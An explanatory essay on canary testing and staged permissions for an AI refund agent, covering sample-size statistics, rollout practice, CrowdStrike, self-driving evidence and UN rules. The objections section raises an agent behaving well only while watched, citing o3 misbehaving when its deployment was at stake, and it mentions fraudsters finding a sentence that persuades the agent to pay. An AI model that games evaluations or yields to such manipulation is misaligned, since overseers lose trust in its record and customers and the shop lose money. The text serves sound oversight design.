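To support a claim that the agent is no worse, the team can use a non-inferiority test. It chooses the largest acceptable difference in advance, for example 1 percentage point, and passes the agent only if the whole interval lies below that limit. The agent in the example would fail because its interval reaches 1.1 points. If the agent and the staff each make mistakes in 1 per cent of cases, the shop would need about 1,550 tasks in each group for an 80 per cent chance of passing.

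Google's service reports no confidence score, so that the release software doesn't need its own rules for interpreting one. That makes sense for an automatic decision about a web server. A manager deciding whether an agent may pay refunds should see the confidence interval, because its width should affect the decision even when the agent passes.

"Worse" also needs a definition. Davidovič and Beyer mention a hypothetical new version that takes twice as long per request but does a much better job. Their service would flag the delay as a fault wherever the new version ran. The refund agent could fail the same way if it took longer than the staff because it always waited for a photograph.

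### Size, time and the choice of measures

A small canary limits the damage by exposing fewer people to a bad agent, but it takes longer than a large one to produce a result. In that time, prices, products and customers change, and other planned releases have to wait. Google adds that a canary should cover the busy hours, when faults caused by heavy load appear, and enough different requests to be representative. A service whose requests are all alike needs less traffic than one with varied requests, like the shop's.

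Adding measures also increases the chance of a false alarm. If each measure has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a harmless agent has a 23 per cent chance of failing at least one of five independent measures, and a 64 per cent chance with 20. Google suggests ranking possible measures by how well they indicate problems that users would notice and keeping perhaps no more than a dozen. Davidovič and Beyer found that good measures were surprisingly rare, and that a few good ones usually worked much better than a long list.

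The shop could judge the canary by the money it pays out wrongly, the valid claims it refuses, the payments customers dispute with their banks, and the requests customers reopen within a week. Memory use and message length can help explain why a canary failed, but they shouldn't be reasons to fail it.

Combining the measures can hide a failure. According to Spinnaker, if one measure in a large group fails while the rest pass, the group still gets a passing score. Spinnaker lets teams mark a measure as critical, so that its failure alone fails the canary.

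Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge that their service makes only relative comparisons, which work extremely badly for measures that are usually zero. If the staff send no refunds to a stranger's account in a typical month, the agent's first one is an infinite relative increase. The shop could instead set a limit in advance, so that a single such refund pauses the canary while somebody investigates.

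The team can test the analysis before relying on it. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley draw on experience at Google and the navigation company Waze to suggest running it on a version known to be good, on one known to be bad, and on two identical versions. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate will fail identical versions about one time in twenty, although Davidovich and Chamley say such versions should always pass. If a shop sees failures much more often than that, it has a problem with its groups or its measures. The shop can run the identical-versions check without the agent by randomly dividing cases handled by staff into two groups.

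Evidence for the value of canaries comes mostly from companies that use them. Waze estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents. Davidovič and Beyer believe their canary service has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and they report noticeably more such outages in groups at Google that don't use it. Those groups may differ in other ways. Davidovič and Beyer also say they struggled to measure the effect, since nobody knows how bad a prevented outage would have been.

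### How many tasks are enough?

Suppose the agent completes its first 1,000 tasks without a serious mistake. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of no failures in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 tasks the bound is about 0.3 per cent. An agent that makes no serious mistakes on its first day could therefore still average as many as three per 1,000 requests, or about 150 a day if it took over all 50,000.

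Comparing the agent with the staff usually takes more tasks. The number depends on the difference the shop wants to detect and on two kinds of error. A two-sided 5 per cent level means that if the agent and the staff are equally good, the test reports a difference between them 5 per cent of the time. A power of 80 per cent means that if the difference is real, the test detects it 80 per cent of the time. With failure rates of p₁ and p₂, each group needs about:

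n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The number 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power.

| Staff's failure rate | Agent's failure rate | Tasks needed in each group | Time at 1,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 200 | a few hours |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 | just over 2 days |
| 1% | 1.1% | about 163,000 | 163 days |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 | 24 days |
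| 0.01% | 0.02% | about 235,000 | 235 days |

When failures are ten times as rare, the shop needs about ten times as many tasks to detect a doubling of the failure rate. Smaller increases also take more tasks to detect. A rise from 1 to 1.1 per cent takes about 70 times as many as a rise from 1 to 2 per cent.

If an agent fails twice as often as the staff, a canary just large enough to detect the difference will cause, on average, about 23 more failures than the staff would have caused in the same number of tasks. This holds whether the failure rate rises from 1 to 2 per cent (2,300 × 0.01) or from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent (235,000 × 0.0001). If each failure costs the shop 48 euros, the extra failures cost about 1,100 euros, which is probably worth paying to learn that the agent is worse than the staff. But the shop may not be willing to cause 23 more failures if each one exposes a customer's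 bank details.

The shop can reduce the number of canary tasks by checking more of the staff's cases. If all 49,000 daily staff requests serve as the control group, detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 2 per cent takes at least a third fewer canary tasks. This takes little work if software can count the failures, but a lot if a person has to read every case.

Spinnaker's rule of thumb is to collect at least 50 data points for each measure in each run. Each data point is a periodic reading, such as the error rate for one minute, so 50 of them can cover millions of web requests or a few dozen refunds. The number of tasks matters much more than the number of data points for detecting rare mistakes.

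### Checking the results every day

The sample sizes in the table are for a team that tests the results once, at the end. In practice somebody will look every morning, and each look raises the chance of a false alarm. If the agent is exactly as good as the staff and the team rolls it back the first time a test at the 5 per cent level is significant, the chance of a false alarm is about 14 per cent with five evenly spaced looks and 19 per cent with ten.

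Testing only at the end would avoid the extra false alarms from repeated looks, but the shop can't leave a harmful agent running until then. A sequential test allows several looks while keeping the total chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent. With five planned looks, the team can require a p-value below about 0.016 each time, though the canary may then need up to 23 per cent more tasks for the same power. Alternatively, the team can require very strong evidence in the first days and use nearly the usual 5 per cent level at the end. This adds only about 3 per cent to the maximum number of tasks, but it takes longer to stop a moderately bad agent.

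Some sequential tests let the team check the results after every task. Suppose the shop knows from years of records that its staff fail in 1 per cent of cases, and it wants to stop an agent that fails in 2 per cent. The team keeps a running likelihood ratio, which starts at 1. Each failure doubles the ratio, because a failure is twice as likely at 2 per cent as at 1 per cent. Each success multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. The team rolls the agent back when the ratio reaches 20.

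If the agent's failure rate is 1 per cent or lower, the ratio has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often the team checks it. Five failures in the first 50 tasks would be enough to reach 20. An agent that fails in 5 per cent of cases would complete roughly 130 tasks on average before the test stopped it, and one that fails in 2 per cent would complete between 800 and 900. The test therefore stops a very bad agent within hours. These task counts are low partly because the test treats the staff's failure rate as known, and estimating that rate from a control group would take more tasks.

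The shop can allow a rollback for harm at any time but an extension for good results only on the planned date. An agent that looks excellent after two days may have been lucky, and a mistaken extension affects far more customers than a mistaken rollback. Spinnaker's suggested settings are similar. They divide a three-hour canary into three runs, each scored out of 100. A score below 75 in any run ends the canary at once, but the canary passes only if the last run scores at least 95. These are starting values for teams to adjust, so they don't guarantee a particular rate of false alarms.

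Repeating a failed canary gives a bad agent more chances to pass by luck. If it has a 20 per cent chance of passing on each attempt, it has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once in five. Retries are riskier still with Google's service, which learns what is normal for each system from earlier results. Davidovič and Beyer warn that if users keep retrying a dangerous change, the service eventually treats the danger as normal and stops flagging it.

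### The limit for rare harms

Driving shows how quickly the required amount of evidence grows when the harm is rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The calculation for a perfect record is the same as for the shop's 1,000 tasks, with miles in place of tasks:

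n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years, without a single death.

Realistically, the cars would have some fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating it, this time with a one-sided 5 per cent test. The same hundred cars would need 518 years to drive that far. At the assumed rate, about 99 people would die over that distance, compared with about 124 with human drivers.

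Even these figures are optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that the human death rate is known and constant. Less demanding claims need less evidence; for example, showing that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers would take about 3.9 million miles without an injury.

Fleets have since grown well beyond a hundred cars. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 and were adding over 4 million a week. At that pace, 11 billion miles would still take more than 50 years. Waymo doesn't yet report deaths as a separate category because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

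Waymo has much stronger evidence on injuries. It reports that its cars had 94 per cent fewer crashes involving serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, or about 3 instead of the 50 expected at the human rate. A difference that large can be detected much sooner than Kalra and Paddock's 20 per cent. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million of Waymo's miles. Its article *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile. In Austin, where the sample was relatively small, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate.

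Waymo combines results from all its software versions because separating them would leave too little data for each. The combined results are good evidence about the service over several years but weaker evidence about the newest version, for which Waymo relies on a safety review before release. A shop that replaces its agent's model every two months can likewise either pool the versions and assume they fail at similar rates, or start counting again with each new model.

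*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if nobody knew anything about it except its mileage. The post describes work on how much driving adds to the confidence that developers already have. Starting from some confidence is more realistic, because nobody would build such a car without many precautions. But the post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that the result depends heavily on how much confidence the developers can justify beforehand. The shop is in the same position with rare harms, and a canary can add only a little to what the shop knows from the agent's design and from deliberate tests.

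### CrowdStrike, July 2024

Canaries are much better at catching a change that fails immediately and often than one that fails late or rarely. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to computers running its Falcon software, and Windows machines around the world crashed. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate of about 8.5 million machines, under 1 per cent of all Windows devices, and describes major disruption at hospitals and airlines.

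CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a missing input value. Falcon compares activity on a computer with patterns that CrowdStrike sends out. In February 2024 the company introduced a new kind of pattern with 21 fields, but the code on the computer supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because every pattern of this kind had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never tried to read the missing value.

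The new kind of pattern passed manual tests and 12 automated test cases. On 5 March it also passed a stress test in a staging environment with various operating systems and workloads. CrowdStrike released one pattern that day and three more in April, and all four worked in production. On 19 July it released two more, one of which required a specific value in field 21. That pattern passed the automated check before release because the check was written as if the computer would supply 21 values. Falcon then read past the end of the list of values in memory, and Windows crashed.

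More tests of the same kind would not have found the fault, because they all used a wildcard in the relevant field. The four successful releases did provide production evidence, but only about patterns with that wildcard, so a canary in March would have passed too.

A canary of the July update would probably have caught the fault, because machines crashed at the next relevant signal from the operating system. CrowdStrike already released Falcon's program code in stages, starting with its own staff and then early adopters, but it did not do this for patterns. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) promised staged releases for patterns too, beginning with a canary. If the company had first sent the update to one in a hundred of the machines that later crashed and waited for the results, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

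That calculation assumes somebody would have noticed the crashes. A crashed computer may be unable to report an error, so the monitoring has to count machines that stop reporting. When a security company stages its updates, customers in the later stages also wait longer for protection against a new attack.

Withdrawing a change can take much less time than repairing its effects. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but many of the others were stuck in a cycle of crashing and restarting. Ten days later, the number of Windows machines connected to CrowdStrike was back to about 99 per cent of its earlier level.

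### What is harder with an agent

A faulty web server usually returns an error within seconds, and the harm mostly ends when engineers restore the old version. A refund agent can do harm that nobody notices for weeks and that a rollback doesn't undo. The Google and Spinnaker guidance is for conventional software, so applying it to the agent takes some extrapolation.

**Irreversible actions.** The shop can hold each refund for 24 hours so that it can cancel the latest ones if it finds a fault. Honest customers then wait a day longer. The control group's refunds have to be held too, or the delay will make the agent look worse. A limit of 50 euros per refund is simpler, but then the canary provides no evidence about larger refunds.

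Some harm appears only weeks after the agent acts. Suppose customers dispute a payment with their bank 21 days after it was made. On the last day of a 28-day canary, the shop will have seen disputes only over payments made in the first seven days, which cover a quarter of the agent's tasks. It should stop giving the agent new requests and follow the old ones for another three weeks before reaching a verdict. During those weeks the staff do all the work, and the supplier may replace the model.

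The shop has to link each dispute to the original decision. If it counted disputes by the day they arrived, it would blame the agent for refunds that staff had issued the month before. Google describes a similar mistake, in which a half-hour canary is judged by the number of errors in the past hour and fails because of errors from before it began.

A web server returns a status code showing whether it answered a request, but the shop gets no such signal for whether a refund was right, and customers rarely complain about being overpaid. Reviewers therefore have to judge cases from both groups blind, as in the shadow run. At six minutes a case, reviewing the 4,600 needed to detect a rise from 1 to 2 per cent would take 460 hours. Reviewing fewer takes less time but can reveal only larger differences.

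The canary and control groups can affect each other through shared stock and customers. Suppose the agent often sends replacement kettles and uses up the last ones in the warehouse. The staff then have none to send to their own customers, and the control group looks worse because of the agent. Customers can also connect the groups. Google gives the example of a user whose first request goes to the canary and whose second, changed by the canary's reply, goes to the control.

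Assigning customers instead of single requests solves the second problem, since anyone who writes again stays in the same group. To separate the stock, the shop would have to assign whole warehouses. But requests to one warehouse tend to resemble each other, so each additional one provides less new information. If m requests come from each warehouse and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the shop needs this many times as many tasks:

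1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 500 requests per warehouse and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 6, so each group needs nearly 14,000 tasks instead of 2,300. The shop also needs enough warehouses for a fair comparison, which many companies don't have.

A canary can miss how people adapt to the agent. A fraudster who finds a sentence that persuades the agent to pay has little use for it during the canary, because 98 per cent of attempts reach a member of staff. After a full release, it would work every time. Honest customers may stop attaching photographs once they learn that the agent doesn't always ask for them, and staff may check the agent's referrals less carefully as they come to trust it.

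A short canary with a small share of requests can't show these changes. The shop can give the agent more requests in steps, waiting several weeks at each one, and keep sending a random 5 per cent of requests to the staff after the agent has taken over the rest. With this permanent control group, the shop could see whether the agent's results were getting worse compared with the staff's. The shop would have to keep enough trained staff to answer 2,500 requests a day. Even then, the comparison would miss anything that affected both groups, such as a wave of false claims from people who had heard that the shop now paid easily.

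## From test evidence to operational authority

After a successful canary, the shop has to decide what the refund agent may do on its own. It could make a single decision to launch the agent or not, but operational authority consists of separate permissions, and each one calls for different evidence. (All figures about the shop in this section are invented.)

### Five permissions

| Permission | Evidence for granting it | What remains unknown | Reason to withdraw it |
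|---|---|---|---|
| Read messages, orders and tracking data | A run on a made-up customer shows that look-ups change nothing in any connected system | Whether the agent understands what it reads | It looks up a customer who has no open request |
| Draft replies and refunds for staff | Sandbox and replay results, broken down by type of case | Whether staff will check the drafts or just copy them | Staff reject more than one draft in five over a week |
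| Pay after a member of staff approves | A shadow run with blind judging, and a test of how many bad drafts the approvers catch | How customers respond when no approver corrects the agent | Approvers miss more than half of the errors in that test |
| Pay up to 50 euros, with a 24-hour hold | A canary shows that the agent is at most 1 percentage point worse than the staff, after time for bank disputes | How it handles larger refunds, and what fraudsters will learn | It falls below that standard, or sends one refund to a stranger's account |
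| Pay any amount at once, with no way to cancel | A long record of small payments, correct proposals for large ones, and sandbox tests of fraud | How often it makes rare, very expensive mistakes | One serious mistake, or any untested change to the agent |

The shop can grant permissions separately for each kind of request. It can let the agent pay by itself when the courier confirms that a parcel is lost, have it draft replies about damaged goods, and keep it away from suspected fraud.

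Two permissions can be more dangerous together than apart. An agent that can read every customer's address but can't send messages has no easy way to leak one. With both permissions, it could send one customer's address to another customer. The team therefore has to repeat its checks whenever it adds a permission, even a minor one.

An agent can fail customers even if it has no authority to issue payments. In Ritchie and colleagues' simulated computer-parts shop, GPT-5 had to find support tickets that belonged under "returns". It read one from a parent who wanted a refund because a child had used the parent's card, and who said the package had arrived. GPT-5 left the ticket where it was. In a real shop, the request might have waited for days in the wrong queue.

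When a member of staff approves each payment, the results measure the combined performance of the agent and the approver. Suppose 5 per cent of the agent's drafts are wrong and the approvers catch 60 per cent of those. Then 2 per cent of drafts lead to wrong payments, which would rise to 5 per cent if the shop removed the approvers. The team should therefore save each draft before anyone corrects it.

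A legal guide to contracts for agent trials, published on Mondaq, distinguishes theoretical oversight, where a person could stop the agent, from practical oversight, where that person also has a real chance of knowing when to. It suggests that reviewers' catch rates may matter as much as the agent's error rate. The shop can measure catch rates by slipping deliberately wrong drafts into the queue and blocking any payment that results. It should repeat the test, because approvers have less reason to read closely if bad drafts become rare.

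The fourth row of the table is circular, because the evidence for letting the agent pay comes from a canary in which it already pays. Sandbox, replay and shadow results can only support the decision to start that canary. The shop has to grant a small version of the permission before it has the evidence for the full one, so it needs to know how much a bad agent could cost.

### The exposure calculation

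A team can estimate that cost by multiplying four numbers:

exposure = tasks per hour × failure rate × loss per failure × hours until detection and rollback

Suppose the agent makes 400 payments an hour, 2 per cent of them are wrong, and the average wrong payment costs 120 euros. If it takes 24 hours to notice the problem and return the work to the staff, the exposure is 400 × 0.02 × 120 × 24, or 23,040 euros.

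| Invented example | Failure rate | Loss per failure | Hours | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 120 euros | 24 | 23,040 euros |
| Half the failure rate | 1% | 120 euros | 24 | 11,520 euros |
| Refund cap of 50 euros | 2% | 30 euros | 24 | 5,760 euros |
| Rollback within 2 hours | 2% | 120 euros | 2 | 1,920 euros |
| Cap and 2-hour rollback | 2% | 30 euros | 2 | 480 euros |

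Halving any of the four numbers in the formula halves the exposure. The cap and the rollback matter so much here because the shop can change them by a large factor and verify the change. It can test the cap in a minute by trying a 51-euro payment. Reducing the exposure to 480 euros through accuracy alone would require the agent to make no more than one mistake in 2,400 payments, and the shop would need about 7,200 consecutive payments without a mistake to have good evidence of that.

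The cap has a cost, because staff have to handle every larger refund. (The table assumes that the shop gives the agent enough extra small requests to keep it at 400 payments an hour.)

Most of the hours may pass before anyone notices a problem. A switch that returns the work to staff within a minute is little help if the shop learns of wrong payments only when a bank disputes them three weeks later. Over those 21 days, the agent at the starting point would cost 483,840 euros. Reviewing a random sample of payments every hour would shorten the time to detection. If the shop also holds each payment for 24 hours and finds the fault within two hours, it can stop the wrong payments before any money leaves.

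The calculation gives the average loss at a steady failure rate of 2 per cent, but a software fault or a successful attack could raise that rate to 100 per cent. With the cap and the two-hour rollback, but no hold, the loss could reach 40,000 euros instead of 480. An attacker might also make the agent pay more often than 400 times an hour. A ceiling on total refunds limits the damage, but it has to leave room for valid ones. The agent normally pays out 12,000 euros an hour (400 refunds of 30 euros each), so the shop might set an hourly ceiling of 15,000 euros. An attack could still take 30,000 euros in two hours. Limits per customer would reduce that loss further, though an attacker could get around them by opening more accounts.

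### When evidence expires

If the shop changes the model, the prompt, a tool or a permission, it has a new candidate, and the old results describe the previous one. A change in the case mix also makes the old results out of date, even though the agent is the same. The fidelity record should show when any of these last changed.

A better model does not always make a better agent. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that a new model can break a workflow that developers built around the old model's behaviour, so some teams keep both models running. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 AI product companies and found that 63 per cent had little confidence that model updates were improving their products.

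Repeating every test after every edit would be very slow. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* suggests that organisations sort changes into risk tiers before testing them. New wording might be low risk, a new way of routing tasks medium risk, and a change to payments or access to private data high risk. The tier determines the size and length of the canary and who has to approve it. For the shop, a reworded greeting might need only another sandbox run, while raising the cap from 50 to 200 euros would need a new canary.

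The tiers depend on guesses about how much a change matters, and those guesses can be wrong. A small change to a simulated customer's instructions shifted Seshadri and colleagues' results, and a reworded prompt could affect the agent just as unexpectedly.

Comparing each version only with the previous one can also hide a slow decline. If the shop accepts any version that is at most 1 percentage point worse than its predecessor, the fifth replacement could be 5 points worse than the original without failing a test. The proposal therefore compares every candidate with a fixed reference version. When the shop eventually replaces the reference, it tests the new one against the old one and counts the allowance it used. If ε is the allowance for the current candidate and ρₖ the allowance for the reference's *k*-th replacement, then

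largest permitted decline since the original = ε + Σ ρₖ

With three replacements and an allowance of 1 point each time, the current agent could be up to 4 points worse than the original. The shop can set a limit on that total in advance. But the sum is valid only while the shop measures success the same way on the same mix of cases, which it probably won't do over several years.

### Freezing the candidate and naming who may stop it

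Under the 2026 proposal, the shop would also freeze the candidate for the whole canary. If a developer corrects the prompt on day 10 of 28, the final result combines data from two agents, and the shop would be giving authority to the second, which was tested for only part of the canary. An agent that keeps notes on past customers changes without anyone editing it, so the shop has to turn the notes off or clear them after each request. If the agent must adapt during the canary, under the proposal each resulting version counts as a new candidate unless the team has a separate, justified method for testing a system that learns.

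Under the proposal, a canary should have an explicit stop condition and someone with clear authority to stop it. If nobody is named, an employee who sees a refund go to a stranger on a Saturday night may not know whether she is allowed to stop a system her manager launched on Friday. The shop could let any shift leader stop the agent but let only the head of payments restart it.

The team should also rehearse the rollback. Restoring an old prompt may not be enough if the new version has changed the agent's stored notes or relies on a newer version of a tool. The proposal's recovery package can include the earlier configuration, the matching tool versions and any steps to convert the data back.

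These ideas are sensible engineering, but the paper reports no trial on a real agent. Its one experiment is a statistical simulation of 3,000 campaigns, each with ten proposed updates, about half of them harmful. When the grader scored updates so generously that harmful ones looked good, a rule that relied on its scores accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 campaigns. The paper's proposed rule, which first measures the grader's error on separate tasks, accepted no harmful updates.

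### How teams limit their agents

Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents between April and November 2025. Their main results cover 86 systems in production or pilots. Of the 60 systems whose developers said how many steps they run before a person intervenes, 68 per cent run at most 10 and 47 per cent run fewer than five.

The interviews describe restrictions much like the shop's permissions. One agent investigates faults in online services and writes reports for engineers but can't change anything in production. Another recommends fixes, which engineers then carry out. A third has the same access rights as the employee using it. Sixteen of the 20 teams gave their agents a predefined workflow, and the only team that allowed unrestricted exploration kept it inside a sandbox.

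The number of steps is a poor measure of authority, because an agent can pay 5,000 euros in one step or make fifty look-ups without changing anything. The survey includes only systems that reached a pilot or production, so it can't show that the limits made them succeed. Pan and colleagues recruited many respondents through their own networks and advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

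Researchers explain the limits differently. Ritchie and colleagues take them as a sign that models aren't yet capable enough, because even the best models of 2025 often failed in their simulated shop. Pan and colleagues also found that teams often had trouble checking the agents' work. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark of their own, and the developers of an AI agent for insurance learned of its mistakes only later, through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

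If models' abilities were the main obstacle, teams should already be relaxing the limits, because today's models are much stronger than those of 2025. If the obstacle is checking decisions, a better model will make little difference until teams can find wrong decisions sooner. The refund shop has trouble finding its wrong decisions whichever model it uses, because customers rarely report overpayments.

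### The United Nations rules on automated driving

Regulators of self-driving cars face the same decision with much more at stake. A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and then keep monitoring the cars in service. They must also show that their test environments, including the virtual ones, are credible. Under a similar rule, nobody in the shop could cite a sandbox result without its fidelity record.

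Each kind of evidence can make up for a weakness in another. A simulator can simulate a child stepping in front of the car ten thousand times. A track test can show whether the real brakes behave like the simulated ones. A road trial adds drivers whose behavior is unscripted, and monitoring can find problems too rare to appear in the earlier tests.

The manufacturer brings this evidence together in a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on sale. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation, the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This lets assessors consider faults that no standard test covers, but it makes the outcome depend on how well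 they judge the argument.

Some of the requirements resemble the proposal for AI agents. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that the rules assume the software will not change its driving by learning in the vehicle. Manufacturers must also be able to shut the system down remotely and keep it off until it is reauthorised. Each system is assessed within its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to drive. A manufacturer that began with dry motorways and later added snow would be doing much the same as a shop that extended its agent from lost parcels to damaged goods.

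As of early October 2026, the binding version is not yet in force. It is draft Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Under a United Nations (2026) notification dated 30 July, members have six months to object. The regulation will be considered adopted and take effect unless more than a fifth of them object. It therefore can't take effect before late January 2027, although UN News reported in June that this would take about a month. Members seem unlikely to raise enough objections to block it. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, more than half of the 62 members took part in the June vote, and all of them agreed.

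The forum adopted a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. The regulation binds nobody directly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road-safety regulator, explains that each country is expected to start adopting such a regulation into its national rules, but can decline if it gives written reasons. There is no record yet of how well either set of rules works in practice.

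### Objections to staged authority

Staging delays the benefits of a good agent. Suppose staff wrongly refuse 1 per cent of refund requests and the agent would wrongly refuse only 0.5 per cent. At 50,000 requests a day, waiting means that 250 more customers a day are denied a refund they were owed, or 21,000 over twelve weeks. Cautious tests also reject good candidates. In the 2026 proposal's simulation, the rule that kept out every harmful update also rejected between a quarter and a half of the good ones when it had 5,000 tasks for each measurement. Qin and colleagues' staged process likewise lost most of the improvement from new robot skills.

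The best reply is that the shop doesn't know in advance that the agent is better, and an agent that refused 1.5 per cent of requests would do as much harm as the good one would prevent. The shop can also shorten the delay where the exposure is small; for example, small refunds for lost parcels don't have to wait for evidence about fraud. But the shop may still move too slowly, because the agent's wrong payments are easy to see and nobody counts the customers whom staff wrongly refuse in the meantime.

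A staged rollout also turns early customers into test subjects, usually without asking them. But every release has first users, and a canary deployment reduces their number and lets the shop monitor them more closely. The shop can tell customers that an agent is handling their request, let them switch to a person, and compensate them for mistakes. Many of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed start with their own employees, who are better able to notice errors but don't bring the same problems as customers.

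That reply leaves the question of consent open. If the shop asks for volunteers, it will get people who are comfortable with AI, and the results may not apply to other customers. Random assignment would expose some customers to a risk they never accepted. The risk would also be unequal, since an agent may give worse service to people who write in certain dialects.

A third worry is that starting with small permissions may reward an agent that behaves well only while its authority is small. The agent might never have handled a claim large enough to reveal a fault. A more capable model might also recognise that it is on trial and behave well until it has more authority. This concern is not purely speculative, since OpenAI's o3 misbehaved when a high score threatened its deployment.

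The shop can hide the limit by giving the agent a payment tool that appears to accept any amount, while the harness holds every payment above 50 euros for staff review. The team can then see how the agent would handle a 2,000-euro claim without letting it pay. Raising the limit in small steps helps for the same reason. But the agent may work out from the delayed payments that somebody is checking them. If it suspects this, a good record can't show whether it is only waiting for the checks to end. Spending limits and spot checks work whatever the agent's reasons for behaving well, so they should stay in place after the trial.

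The hardest objection to a canary is that it measures failures by letting them happen, which is no use if a single failure would be intolerable. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends identifying irreversible actions before the candidate starts and putting stricter controls on them. Often the shop can remove the dangerous ability altogether. If the payment tool can refund only the card used for the order, the agent can't send the money to a stranger, and if only the payment provider stores the card numbers, the agent can't reveal them.

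Some jobs require dangerous abilities. A car that can drive at 100 km/h, for example, can kill someone. A human approver who has to catch one disastrous action in a million is almost as hard to test as the system itself. The United Nations rules require manufacturers to show that a vehicle poses "no unreasonable risk", which accepts some risk. Tests can help estimate that risk, but someone still has to decide how much is reasonable, and on whose behalf.
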